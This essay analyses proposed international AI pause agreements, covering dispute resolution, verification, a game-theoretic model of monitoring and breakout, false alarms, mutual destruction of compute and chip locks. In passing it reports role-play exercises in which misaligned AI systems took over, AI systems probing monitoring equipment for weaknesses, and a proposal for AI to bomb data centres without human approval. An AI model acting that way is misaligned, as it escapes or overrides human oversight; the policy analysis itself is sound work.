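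Plan A has much less detail on how the members would settle a disagreement before then. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release, which could be very valuable but would undermine developers' pre-release safety checks. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents bargain, trade threats and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States. In general, the Consortium bans a training practice everywhere if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

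A blog post called *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half an agreement because it lacks a procedure for ordinary disputes. Treaties normally narrow what the parties can fight about, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures are supposed to do. Under Plan A, each country could destroy much of the other's AI computing capacity but would lose its own by doing so, and before accepting that it would want to know how ordinary disputes would be handled. The post also argues that a procedure would probably be hard to agree on, because one acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would want to give smaller countries the deciding vote.

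One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had made the right choice. He or she invited the critic to suggest something better than power politics, and argued that public research and a credible threat would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each dispute. This may well be true once the deal exists, but it doesn't address the critic's main worry that governments might refuse to sign a deal with so few rules.

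The comparison with the trade system is a little generous, since the United States disabled that system's highest tribunal by blocking appointments. Written procedures don't bind a great power determined to ignore them, but they can settle smaller questions that would otherwise reach the presidents. One important question left open in the 2031 episode is whether the Chinese company may continue its work while the presidents argue. Letting it continue gives China a reason to drag out the talks, while making it stop lets the United States hold up any Chinese project by objecting to it. A rule that puts a disputed method on hold for, say, 60 days while outside experts examine it would limit both tactics.

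Bargaining power also changes over time. Plan A deliberately lets Chinese companies catch up, so China could expect to win more of these arguments in 2034 than in 2030, and the United States would know this when it signed. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman considers this the central problem. Access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract China, but these are the concessions the United States is least likely to make, and China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Friedman would start with narrower obligations, concessions that each side could take back, withdrawal periods and outside help with disputes.

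Friedman also reports that the Plan A team itself estimates a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. This figure is second-hand and Friedman doesn't explain how the team reached it, so it shouldn't carry much weight. "Seriously impaired" could also cover anything from a few missed inspections to a secret training programme.

Taken at face value, the figure is equivalent to a risk of about 6.3 per cent a year, if the risk is the same every year. The deal in the scenario has to last about 11 years, from 2029 to 2040, and would have about a 49 per cent chance of surviving intact. In practice, the risk would probably vary. It might be highest in the first years, while inspectors are still looking for hidden chips, or near the end, when the systems are most valuable and each side is most afraid that the other will move first.

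A late collapse would also leave the parties with much more computing power for a race. Plan A relies on larger data centres for its progress, so by 2034 the world has computing power equal to 60 billion H100s. If the deal fell apart that year, safety researchers would have had five more years to work, but governments could use all those chips to resume the race they had stopped in 2029.

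## How does undetected cheating limit an AI agreement?

A fallback procedure can't start until somebody notices a violation. If state B can train and use a model above the compute cap before state A finds out, A's right to respond is worth little. Governments know this before they sign, so the chance of undetected cheating affects which limits they will accept and how long they will keep them.

### Late, doubtful and uncheckable violations

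Suppose inspectors prove that B trained a forbidden model, but only after B has begun to use it. By then, A's window to respond has closed. A needed faster detection or enough idle chips to catch up quickly, not better rules of evidence.

A may also see signs of a violation while it still has time to act. For example, a data centre that B says is serving customers might draw as much power at night as during the day, and B might answer that it processes scientific data overnight. Britain and the United States were in a similar position with Japan's battleships in 1938. In such cases, A needs a quick way to check and a response that does little damage if B is innocent.

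Other promises are almost impossible to check. B might promise not to look for more efficient training methods, but a small team could do much of that work on a few chips. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes workable ways to verify some AI agreements, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI-enabled devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. No response procedure helps if A will never have evidence of cheating. The negotiators could replace such a promise with a limit on something visible, such as the number of chips in one place, or include it only as a statement of good intentions that the rest of the treaty doesn't depend on.

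### Why not inspect everything?

More inspection could help catch secret cheating, but it can also make a state less safe. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control.

In one model of arms control, one state might arm and another might monitor it. For an agreement to hold, monitoring must make cheating risky enough to deter the first state. But inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons also learn where its defences are weak. If they learn too much, the monitoring state may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. The other state foresees this and refuses to let the inspectors in. If deterring cheating requires more inspection than would be safe, the two states can't make a deal, even though both would gain from one.

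If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the suspected state could allow full inspection. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

Iraq is their most striking case. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction, but it was also trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. The Iraqi office that hid the weapons programmes also handled Saddam's personal security, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq therefore obstructed visits to that office and to Saddam's palaces. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

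In 1938, Hull improvised a rule that a refusal to answer justified a response. In Iraq, that rule would have led to the wrong conclusion.

While negotiating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to check compliance without exposing too many other secrets. The Americans first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised they couldn't accept this themselves because Soviet inspectors would see their most sensitive factories. The treaty allowed more limited inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

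The naval treaties between the wars had no inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, spies and newspapers were enough, because a battleship took years to build in plain sight. This slightly overstates how well countries could detect cheating. The British Admiralty expected to notice any large excess over the treaty limits, but in 1938 the British and Americans badly underestimated the size of Japan's new battleships. Although Japan had left the treaties by then, its ships would presumably have been no easier to measure if it had stayed.

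Coe and Vaynman chose which arms races to study, so their cases can't show how often the same problem has prevented agreement elsewhere. But the problem appears in all the arms races they studied, which account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

The conflict between detecting cheating and protecting secrets would probably be severe for AI. A leading company's data centre contains model files, training methods and customers' data, and perhaps work for intelligence agencies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside a laboratory's employees, question them and examine the hardware. This would make it very hard to hide a training run there. But the inspectors could also learn how the leader trains its models, and a rival that copied those methods might gain more from the inspections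 than from cheating. The inspectors would also learn which parts of the building to target in an attack.

Civilian uses make cheating harder to detect. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the dilemma of states that want to restrain military competition in a technology without giving up its civilian benefits. The powers of the 1920s could not agree on limits for air forces partly because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. AI chips also have both civilian and military uses, so inspectors have to find out how the chips are being used as well as count them.

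An AI version of the missile sensor would report only whether a training run exceeded the cap. Alternatively, a neutral organisation could inspect everything and publish only its verdict. Both sides would have to trust that the organisation was impartial and free of the other side's spies. Iraq had good reason to doubt this about its inspectors.

### How much monitoring would deter a breakout?

Imperfect monitoring can be enough to deter cheating if the risk of discovery outweighs the gain. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much monitoring an agreement to pause AI development would need. Gan models two countries that stop making their AI systems more capable but continue safety research. Either country can secretly resume development. If the other finds out in time, it resumes too, and the two race.

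Each country's payoff depends on what happens:

- C if both keep the pause,
- T if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond in time,
- R if both race.

T is larger than C, and C is larger than R. If a country cheats, monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of m per month. The chance that no finding arrives during a response window of w months is then e^(−mw), where e is about 2.718. A country that cheats can therefore expect

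e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R

It complies if C is at least as large as this. Subtracting R from both sides gives

e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R

and taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w

More monitoring is necessary if a successful breakout is worth more, or if the other country has less time to respond.

In the main example, C is 2.5, T is 3.2, R is 1 and w is 12 months. The logarithm of 2.2/1.5 is about 0.383, and dividing by 12 gives about 0.032 findings per month, or an average wait of 31 months for a finding. A country that cheated would have a 68 per cent chance of completing its breakout before anyone noticed.

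Even so, a government gains nothing on average by attempting a breakout. It would have a 68 per cent chance of getting 3.2 and a 32 per cent chance of getting 1, which averages 2.5, the same as complying. But this will not reassure a government that sees a rival's breakout as a disaster, because it would be relying on Gan's estimate of the rival's temptation. To cut the chance of an undetected breakout to 10 per cent, monitoring would have to produce about 0.19 findings per month, six times as many.

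Gan calculates each country's payoff from its chance of surviving and its share of control over the future. Survival is worth 1 and full control is worth 4, which the two countries split equally if both pause or both develop AI. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one develops AI and 40 per cent if both do. Each country's payoff is then 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1 if both develop AI.

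Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and the other national payoffs are illustrative too. The formula is more useful than the numbers, because anyone who disagrees with a payoff can substitute their own. For example, if a successful breakout were worth 6.4 instead of 3.2, deterring it would take about 0.107 findings per month, more than three times the rate needed at 3.2.

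### Why the agreement has a clock

Monitoring also costs money. In Gan's example, each country pays 27 times m, where m is the number of findings per month, and it will not pay more than the 1.5 (C − R) it gains from the agreement. The most monitoring it will accept is therefore 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings per month. At that level, a breakout still has about an even chance of going unnoticed for 12 months. If the response window falls below 6.89 months, deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth.

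The window shrinks even if both countries comply. Gan assumes that they keep buying chips during the pause and their compute doubles every six months. Their AI systems stay the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and takes less time to reach the leader's level.

The weaker country starts six months behind but would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because most of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as it closes the gap. The table shows how its catch-up time, which Gan uses as the leader's response window, falls during a 36-month pause.

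| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after monitoring costs | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The countries would get a payoff of 1 from racing, so by month 24 they would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The limit comes at month 18.9, well before the pause ends.

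How long the agreement holds depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds through month 31.8, after which the pause is due to end before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. If compute doubles every three months, the limit falls to month 10.9. Verified safety research of equal quality in both countries extends the limit to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more.

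Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. If inspections also expose secrets, as Coe and Vaynman argue, monitoring burdens the parties more than Gan assumes, and the agreement fails sooner.

A limit on buying chips would slow or stop the clock. Plan A instead calls for more chips, because its progress relies on larger data centres, and those chips would also help a member that cheated.

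Rivals that are closer together have even less time. A country six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the standard cost the agreement could not start. At half that cost, the agreement could start, but Gan's formula implies it would last only about five months.

If the two countries are equally advanced, whichever cheats takes the lead immediately. How long the agreement lasts then depends on how large a lead the cheater needs to win. If six months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the agreement never starts. If the cheater needs 12 months, the agreement holds until month 12.4, and if it needs 18, until month 22.8.

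The limit also depends on how much control the leader expects to have after a race. If the leader expected 55 per cent instead of half, the limit in the main example would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.8, because the weaker country would gain less from cooperating and have more reason to break out.

These dates depend on assumed payoffs, an assumed monitoring cost, and a simulation based partly on judgements from the AI Futures Project, so they are not forecasts. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked the output. The deterrence formula is easy to verify by hand, but the simulation is harder to check and would benefit from independent replication.

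Gan's definition of success is also questionable. Gan counts the weaker country's breakout as successful once it passes the leader's frozen systems. But in the simulation, the leader still reaches the next major milestone first, even if it waits until the pause ends at month 36 to restart. The weaker country's temporary lead is decisive only if it can use that lead while it lasts, perhaps by disabling its rival's computers.

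### Would A really restart?

Monitoring deters B only if A would act on what it learned. Once A detects a breakout, it can restart its own development or keep waiting while B advances. In Gan's example, restarting gives A the race payoff of 1. Waiting improves A's chance of surviving but gives up its share of control, for a payoff of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. A would therefore restart, and B should expect it to.

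The threat fails if A fears a race too much. With the other numbers unchanged, A would do better to wait if it thought a race had more than about a 53 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. B could then break out without fear of a response, and no amount of monitoring would deter it.

This happens in Gan's own simulation, where the risks are much greater than in the main example. A race from the start of the pause leads to catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent for a 36-month pause that both countries keep. The leader's threat to restart isn't credible until safety research has made a race less dangerous, which takes 6.1 months. After month 10.4, monitoring becomes too expensive. The agreement could hold between those two points, but nothing would protect it during the first six months.

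Gan also models a race with a lower, 28 per cent chance of catastrophe. The threat is then credible immediately, but the pause is worth less to both countries. The agreement holds only through month 0.1 at the standard monitoring cost, and through month 5.3 at half that cost.

The governments with the most reason to want a pause may be the least able to protect it by threatening to race. The MIRI draft instead relies on sanctions and, if necessary, force. Some other proposals call for disabling the violator's chips. These threats also have to be credible, but carrying them out wouldn't require a government to build the system it fears.

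### When A may be wrong

Gan assumes that every finding is true. Coe and Vaynman assume this too, but note that an agreement becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely, because a state that complies may still be punished.

A low rate of false alarms adds up over a long agreement. Suppose monitoring has a 1 per cent chance each month of wrongly finding a violation. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 36 months is 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30 per cent. If two states each face that risk independently, the chance of at least one false alarm between them is about 52 per cent.

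A single alarm would also be weak evidence. At the minimum level of monitoring in Gan's example, a cheating state produces about 0.042 alarms per month, of which 0.032 are true and 0.01 are false. This is about four times the 0.01 produced by a state that complies. If A had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that B was cheating, one alarm should raise this to about 32 per cent. If A punished B at that point, it would be more likely to be punishing an innocent state than a guilty one.

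But if A ignored every uncertain alarm, B could cheat whenever it expected the evidence to be weak. A needs a response that B would want to avoid but that would not end the agreement.

### Temporary and graduated responses

Economists have studied this problem in cartels, whose members secretly agree to keep prices high. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) examines how a cartel can enforce its agreement when demand is uncertain. A member can cheat by selling more than its share, which pushes down the market price. The others see the price but not how much each member sold, so they can't tell whether the price fell because someone cheated or because customers bought less.

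In the model, the members agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all produce as much as they would without a cartel for a fixed period, then go back to restricting output. In Green and Porter's example, the price has a 2.5 per cent chance each week of falling below the trigger and the resulting price war lasts ten weeks, so a price war would happen about once a year.

No member ever cheats in this equilibrium, and they all know that weak demand caused the low price. They still go through with the price war, because if they ignored low prices, each would have a reason to sell more. Green and Porter suggest that the American railway freight cartel of the 1880s may have worked like this.

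For A and B, a similar rule might suspend the cap for two months after an alarm and then restore it. Both states would regard an occasional suspension as necessary to discourage cheating when evidence is imperfect, rather than as a sign that the agreement had failed.

There is reason to doubt that governments would resume complying afterwards. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, a test of Green and Porter's theory, reports that permanent price wars described the participants' behaviour better than temporary ones. Governments might be more disciplined if a treaty set the date for resuming the limits, but they would also have to deal with angry voters and generals.

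A single response may not suit every suspected violation. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, discuss four sources of uncertainty that complicate attempts to restrain an arms race: deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. Under an AI treaty, B might be lying about a training run, or A's analysts might have misread a satellite image. The two governments might disagree about what counts as training, or a company in B might have broken the rules without its government's knowledge.

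This is another argument for a graduated response. A could first ask for an explanation, which might settle a dispute about definitions. If the explanation was inadequate, inspectors could visit the site. If they found a run that a company had hidden from its government, B could have a deadline to shut it down. A would resume training only if B refused or the inspectors found its government responsible.

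Graduated responses have a drawback, however. *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), a blog post, quotes the economist David Pearce on why milder punishments for a wider range of evidence are generally less efficient. Weak evidence distinguishes poorly between good and bad behaviour, so the punishment falls too often on those who complied. It is better to punish severely, but only when the evidence is strong. This argument applies to small penalties for every suspicion, and less to first steps that only collect more evidence.

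### If one breakout could be decisive

Green and Porter assume that a cartel's industry stays much the same over time, so a firm that loses money in a price war can earn it back later. Under an AI agreement, however, a state that has won a decisive lead may never face another round, and two months of training after a false alarm would leave both sides with more capable systems.

A rough extension of Gan's example compares three rules for responding to alarms at the start of a 36-month pause. It keeps the original payoffs and monitoring cost but adds a 1 per cent monthly chance of a false alarm. Under the first rule, every alarm leads to a race and a payoff of 1. Under the second, every alarm leads to a limited response that leaves each country with 1.75, halfway between racing and cooperating. Under the third, inspectors spend a month checking the alarm, and only a confirmed finding leads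 to a race. The extension assumes that inspectors clear nine out of ten false alarms and never clear a real violation.

| Rule | Findings needed per month | Most the countries would pay for | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false alarms (Gan's example) | 0.032 | 0.056 | Yes |
| Every alarm leads to a race | 0.052 | 0.039 | No |
| Every alarm leads to a limited response | 0.075 | 0.047 | No |
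| Inspectors check first | 0.037 | 0.054 | Yes |

The first rule fails because false alarms hurt a country that complies more than one that cheats. A complying country has to avoid a false alarm for 36 months to get the full benefit of the pause, while a cheating country has to avoid an alarm for only 12. With these numbers, the agreement could survive a false-alarm rate of about 0.6 per cent a month, but not 1 per cent.

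A limited response to suspected cheating does less harm if the alarm is false, but it also punishes a country that did cheat only mildly. A mild penalty can't offset the chance of a decisive victory, so more monitoring is necessary to deter cheating.

Checking first works much better because it separates most false alarms from real violations before anyone starts to race. It cuts the chance that a false alarm ends the agreement within 36 months from 30 per cent to under 4 per cent.

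These calculations are too pessimistic in treating a false alarm in month 35 as if it did as much damage as one in month 1. They also assume that inspectors would never clear a guilty state, which is too optimistic.

Checking also uses part of the response window. Gan finds that a one-month delay before the leader can restart moves the limit in the main example from month 18.9 to 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to 10.9. Between close rivals, where the window may be only 4.4 months, a one-month check would use nearly a quarter of it, so inspectors would need to finish within days.

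The treaty could reduce this disadvantage by making B halt the suspected run during the check. B would lose a few days of work if it were innocent, and would make no progress at that site if it were guilty. But this works only for a data centre that A knows about. If B is also training a model somewhere else, the halt gives A no extra time.

If a breakout is valuable enough, even perfect inspectors can't deter it. In Gan's example, the most monitoring that the countries will pay for stops deterring a breakout if success is worth more than about 3.9, not far above the assumed 3.2. Monitoring also fails to deter B if it can finish before A could plausibly detect the breakout. The parties would then have to make a breakout slower or less rewarding, for instance by limiting how many chips each side owns, because a procedure that begins with a finding would come too late.

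## What could happen to AI chips if an agreement broke down?

Suppose states A and B cap training runs for several years while their companies keep buying chips. If the agreement then collapses, they can race with far more compute than they had when they signed it. The agreement could allow this, give each side a way to disable the other's chips, or leave the complying states to act against the violator alone.

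### Letting everyone race

If the agreement provides for nothing else, the default is a race. Each government tells its companies that the cap no longer applies, and a company with enough chips and a plan could start a training run that the agreement had forbidden within days. Nobody has to seize or switch off a data centre, so hospitals and banks keep their AI services. The threat to race is believable because carrying it out requires little sacrifice at first, unless A fears a race so much that it would rather wait while B advances, as in some of Gan's simulations.

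The race itself may do much more harm. The AI Futures Project has run about ten role-playing exercises on Plan A, its proposed deal between the United States and China. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, describes some failures in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In roughly two of the exercises, governments restricted compute for several years but made little progress on alignment. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI systems took over. These results are weak evidence, because the person playing the AI systems may decide whether they are misaligned.

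### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A tries to avoid such a race by returning the parties roughly to where they stood before the deal. Each country could disable or destroy the data centres that the other had built since signing. Kokotajlo imagines this happening if a country started dangerous research and ignored all objections, or stopped letting others see what its data centres were doing. An unrelated war, perhaps over Taiwan, could also end the deal.

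Under the plan, American chips would need a regular coded message from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. If either government stopped sending the messages, the other country's chips would stop working.

A government might worry that its rival had found a way around this lock, so Plan A also puts the new data centres within the rival's reach. The United States would build in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country's troops could move into the other's data centres. Kokotajlo expects the staff to wreck the chips before the troops could take them. That would eliminate the chips with less risk of a world war than if China fired missiles at data centres outside Washington.

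Both methods have political problems. Some people told the project that the United States would never build its data centres in Mongolia, while others thought politicians would distrust a technical lock, so the project proposes both. When the interviewer doubted that Canadians would agree to host Chinese data centres, Kokotajlo replied that another country could do it in return for money, a share of the data centres or a say in how AI develops. A host would also be able to seize the chips itself. Kokotajlo expects difficult negotiations over who may destroy what, and accepts that a deal could fail because of them.

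Countries would also keep some chips in "cold storage", out of their rivals' reach. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a July 2026 critique by Tom Davidson, explains that these reserves match what each country had before the deal. The United States would hold 80 per cent of them, China 8 per cent and the rest of the world 12 per cent. By 2040, their shares of all compute in the scenario are 35, 20 and 45 per cent. China would therefore have more than half as much compute as the United States before the destruction, but only a tenth as much afterwards.

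This should make the deal easier for the United States to sign, because a collapse would restore much of its lead. But it also makes the two threats unequal, because the United States could punish Chinese cheating and come out further ahead in compute, while China would fall further behind by punishing American cheating. China would still keep the software knowledge it had gained from years of published research. Davidson fears that if China had caught up, it could win the race that followed, especially if nobody destroyed the chips.

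The reserves also make hidden chips more important. Davidson estimates that the world's compute will grow about a hundredfold by the start of 2033, so the reserves would be about 1 per cent of the total. If a country had secretly diverted another 1 per cent, its hidden chips would provide as much compute after the destruction as all the official reserves combined.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the project expects inspectors to trace 98.5 per cent of the chips that exist when the deal starts. A secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Losing track of 1.5 per cent of the original chips would be tolerable, since the reserves would be about 65 times as large, but losing track of the same share of all chips made afterwards would not be. Kokotajlo's main reassurance about secret projects is that large public projects would stay ahead of them, but mutual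 destruction would shut the public projects down.

### How fast could the race go?

Davidson's main objection to Plan A is that it holds back software while the world keeps adding chips. Those chips could then fuel a much faster intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research so well that each improvement speeds up the next.

In the plan's projections, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year for four years from 2030, then about 60% a year for the next six. At those rates, the world would have roughly 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040.

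The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase by 2033 would therefore make it 25 times faster (5 × 5), and a ten-thousandfold increase by 2040 would make it 625 times faster (5⁴), which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

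The fivefold figure matters a lot. The table shows how long the same one-year explosion would take under different assumptions.

| Speed-up from each tenfold increase in compute | In 2033 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 23 days |
| 3 times | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 5 times (the project's estimate) | 15 days | 14 hours |

Kokotajlo's rougher estimate in the interview is that a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033, which falls between the last two rows. The times for 2040 are the most doubtful, because some experiments take a fixed time no matter how many chips are available. But even the slowest case in the table would leave governments only weeks to respond in 2040.

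Software adds to the problem, because a defector could immediately adopt all the published methods that members had banned as too dangerous. Over time, more companies and countries would have enough chips and knowledge to start an intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

How much this matters depends on the risk without a deal. Davidson points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion were already 99 per cent likely to cause human extinction, a faster one could hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction was 10 per cent, and a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could create the danger the deal was meant to avoid.

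### Would the threat work?

Destroying compute could prevent this only if someone detected the violation, acted fast enough and was willing to accept the cost, and Davidson doubts that any of these conditions would be met.

If detection took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over. The defector could also copy its model files and research results to a safe place before losing its data centres, giving it a head start in the next race. It might use millions of AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. Davidson therefore suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to help find such weaknesses, but concedes that people trying to strengthen the monitoring would need the same help.

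To address the detection problem, Kokotajlo proposes publishing the research activity of data centres as it happens. A company can plan around an inspector who visits once a month, but it would find it much harder to deceive rival companies, foreign governments and independent scientists who were all watching the same records. This seems a good way to detect dangerous work that a company does in the open. It is less reassuring if the company has tampered with the equipment that produces the records, or if the observers disagree about what the records mean.

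A defector could also disable the locks on its chips in advance, or fly in troops to defend its data centres abroad. Using both locks and foreign sites helps, because the defector would have to defeat both. Davidson adds that the United States should have no military presence in or near the country that hosts its data centres, and that other countries should follow the same rule.

With more than two AI powers, the arrangement is harder to design. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres might be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then no longer stop an intelligence explosion in Europe on its own. It would have to trust China to destroy the data centres it could not reach, even though China and Europe might be working together.

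Davidson worries most about whether the injured state would be willing to punish the defector. The fear of retaliation that keeps each side from attacking in nuclear deterrence could here keep the injured state from responding. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China would lose its own too. To stop the defector from rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and much of their robotic industry, which by the 2030s could be most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips. The pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

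A simple calculation shows how the problem grows. Suppose A would lose L if both sides destroyed each other's compute and D if B's breakout succeeded. Let p be the probability that B is really cheating, and s the chance that destroying its compute would stop it in time. A does better by acting if

p × s × D > L

Suppose D is 10 and s is 0.8. In the deal's early years, when few businesses depend on AI, L might be 1, and A should act if it thinks there is more than a 12.5 per cent chance that B is cheating. If L rises to 5 as AI takes over more of the economy, that threshold rises to 62.5 per cent. If s were only 0.5 because B could have copied its files elsewhere, A would not act in those later years even if it were certain that B was cheating. But if A thought a breakout would kill everyone, D would be enormous and A might act on even a weak alarm.

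Kokotajlo agrees that the costs would be huge but considers this an advantage, because governments shouldn't be able to destroy each other's AI chips over a tariff dispute. They would settle most disagreements with ordinary diplomatic pressure and destroy chips only if something frightened them more than the economic loss.

Kokotajlo also accepts that governments might lose their nerve. If American companies made real progress on alignment and a president who favoured AI let them build superintelligence, other countries might be uneasy but not frightened enough to wreck their economies. He argues that the danger would then probably be smaller than it is today, and that the world would at least have had several slower years to prepare.

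This reply assumes that governments judge the danger fairly well, but Kokotajlo's greatest worry about the plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous. The reply also doesn't help much in Davidson's worst case, where a few days of deliberation would frighten a government enough to act, but the explosion would be over within a few days. The Plan A team itself treats the ability to destroy compute reliably as a condition for building so many data centres.

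A government might also use the lever for reasons unrelated to AI safety. In the discussion under *AI 2040*, the blog post that criticised Plan A's lack of a dispute procedure, its author imagines that China's economy comes to depend less on AI chips than America's does. China could then gain by destroying both sides' compute, and American leaders who foresaw this might refuse to sign. China might also fear that an unstable American president would use the lever on impulse. The prospect of shared losses deters such misuse only if both sides would lose heavily.

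To solve the problem of willingness, Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat more believable. But Britain, France and Germany hesitated for years to use the Iran snapback, which only restored sanctions. Governments seem unlikely to let a machine destroy much of their economies, especially as they would have no time to correct an error.

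### Building fewer chips

Davidson's alternative is to ban new chips and chip factories and let software improve slowly. If the deal collapsed, the parties would have no large stock of new chips to race with, building one would take time, and nobody would have to carry out a costly threat.

In the interview, Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative" but prefers more chips for several reasons besides the difficulty of recalling an algorithm. New kinds of AI system may break existing safety methods, while larger versions of familiar systems probably add less risk. Some safety methods may also need ten times as much computation, such as keeping systems that reason in readable text when a more efficient design would hide its reasoning. A world with plenty of chips could use these methods without the tenfold slowdown they would cause in a world without them.

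Davidson agrees that adding chips is probably the safer way to make AI more capable, and admits that software advances would leak to secret projects more easily. The stronger argument for starting with software is that governments could change course later by building more data centres if software progress turned out to be too dangerous. If they built the data centres first and then found that monitoring didn't work, they would have to destroy some of the most valuable property in the world.

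In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of chips could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. But software would keep improving under a ban on new chips. If the agreement collapsed after ten years, everyone would have better methods to use on the old chips, and no fallback could undo that progress.

### Locks or inspections?

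The advantages a side would gain by breaking an agreement depend on how the agreement controls AI chips. Some designs rely only on verification: the chips can run anything, inspectors report what they ran, and neither side can switch off the other's chips. Others enforce the rules in the hardware, which blocks forbidden training runs unless someone unlocks the chips.

Suppose B starts a forbidden run under a verification-only agreement. If inspectors need 10 days to notice it and A needs 5 more to decide and start its own run, B has a 15-day lead. A can respond quickly because its chips can still run the same kind of job.

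Under a hardware-enforced agreement, B must first get around the locks on its chips. Suppose this takes 60 days. If inspectors notice the tampering during that time, A can respond before B gains anything. If they notice only 10 days after B's run starts, A again needs 5 days to decide, and must then unlock its own chips. With a release procedure that takes one day, B's lead would be 16 days. If A had to break its own locks, which might also take 60 days, the lead would be 75 days.

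Enforcing limits with locks on the chips leaves the first defector a smaller advantage if tampering is slow and easy to spot. If a state can defeat the locks in secret, its advantage may be much larger, because the other states' chips stay locked. A quick release procedure would limit the damage, but the defector must not be able to veto it. For example, the treaty could let any three of five other governments unlock the chips, though those three could also agree to end the limits when nobody had cheated.

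The locks in Plan A carry a greater risk than ones that only block certain training runs. If B secretly disabled the locks on its own chips and then stopped sending messages to A's chips, A would have only its reserve, while B could use all the chips it had bought since the deal began. The foreign sites guard against this, because A could still send troops to B's data centres. Without that second method, giving each country control of its rival's locks would be safe only if the hardware was secure.

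### Acting against the violator alone

The complying states may prefer to keep their own compute and stop only the violator. Article XII of the MIRI draft allows a party to take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not the target has signed the agreement. These actions can include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

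The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and except in an emergency a party should try measures such as sanctions first. It must explain publicly what it is doing and when it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a justified action or treat it as a provocation, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

This threat would be quite believable against a small state, especially if the acting governments thought superintelligence would kill their own citizens. It is much less believable against the United States or China. Both have nuclear weapons, and a promise not to retaliate would mean little to a government that believed the attack was unjustified. The Council also decides by consensus, so it is unlikely to rule against either of its two founding members.

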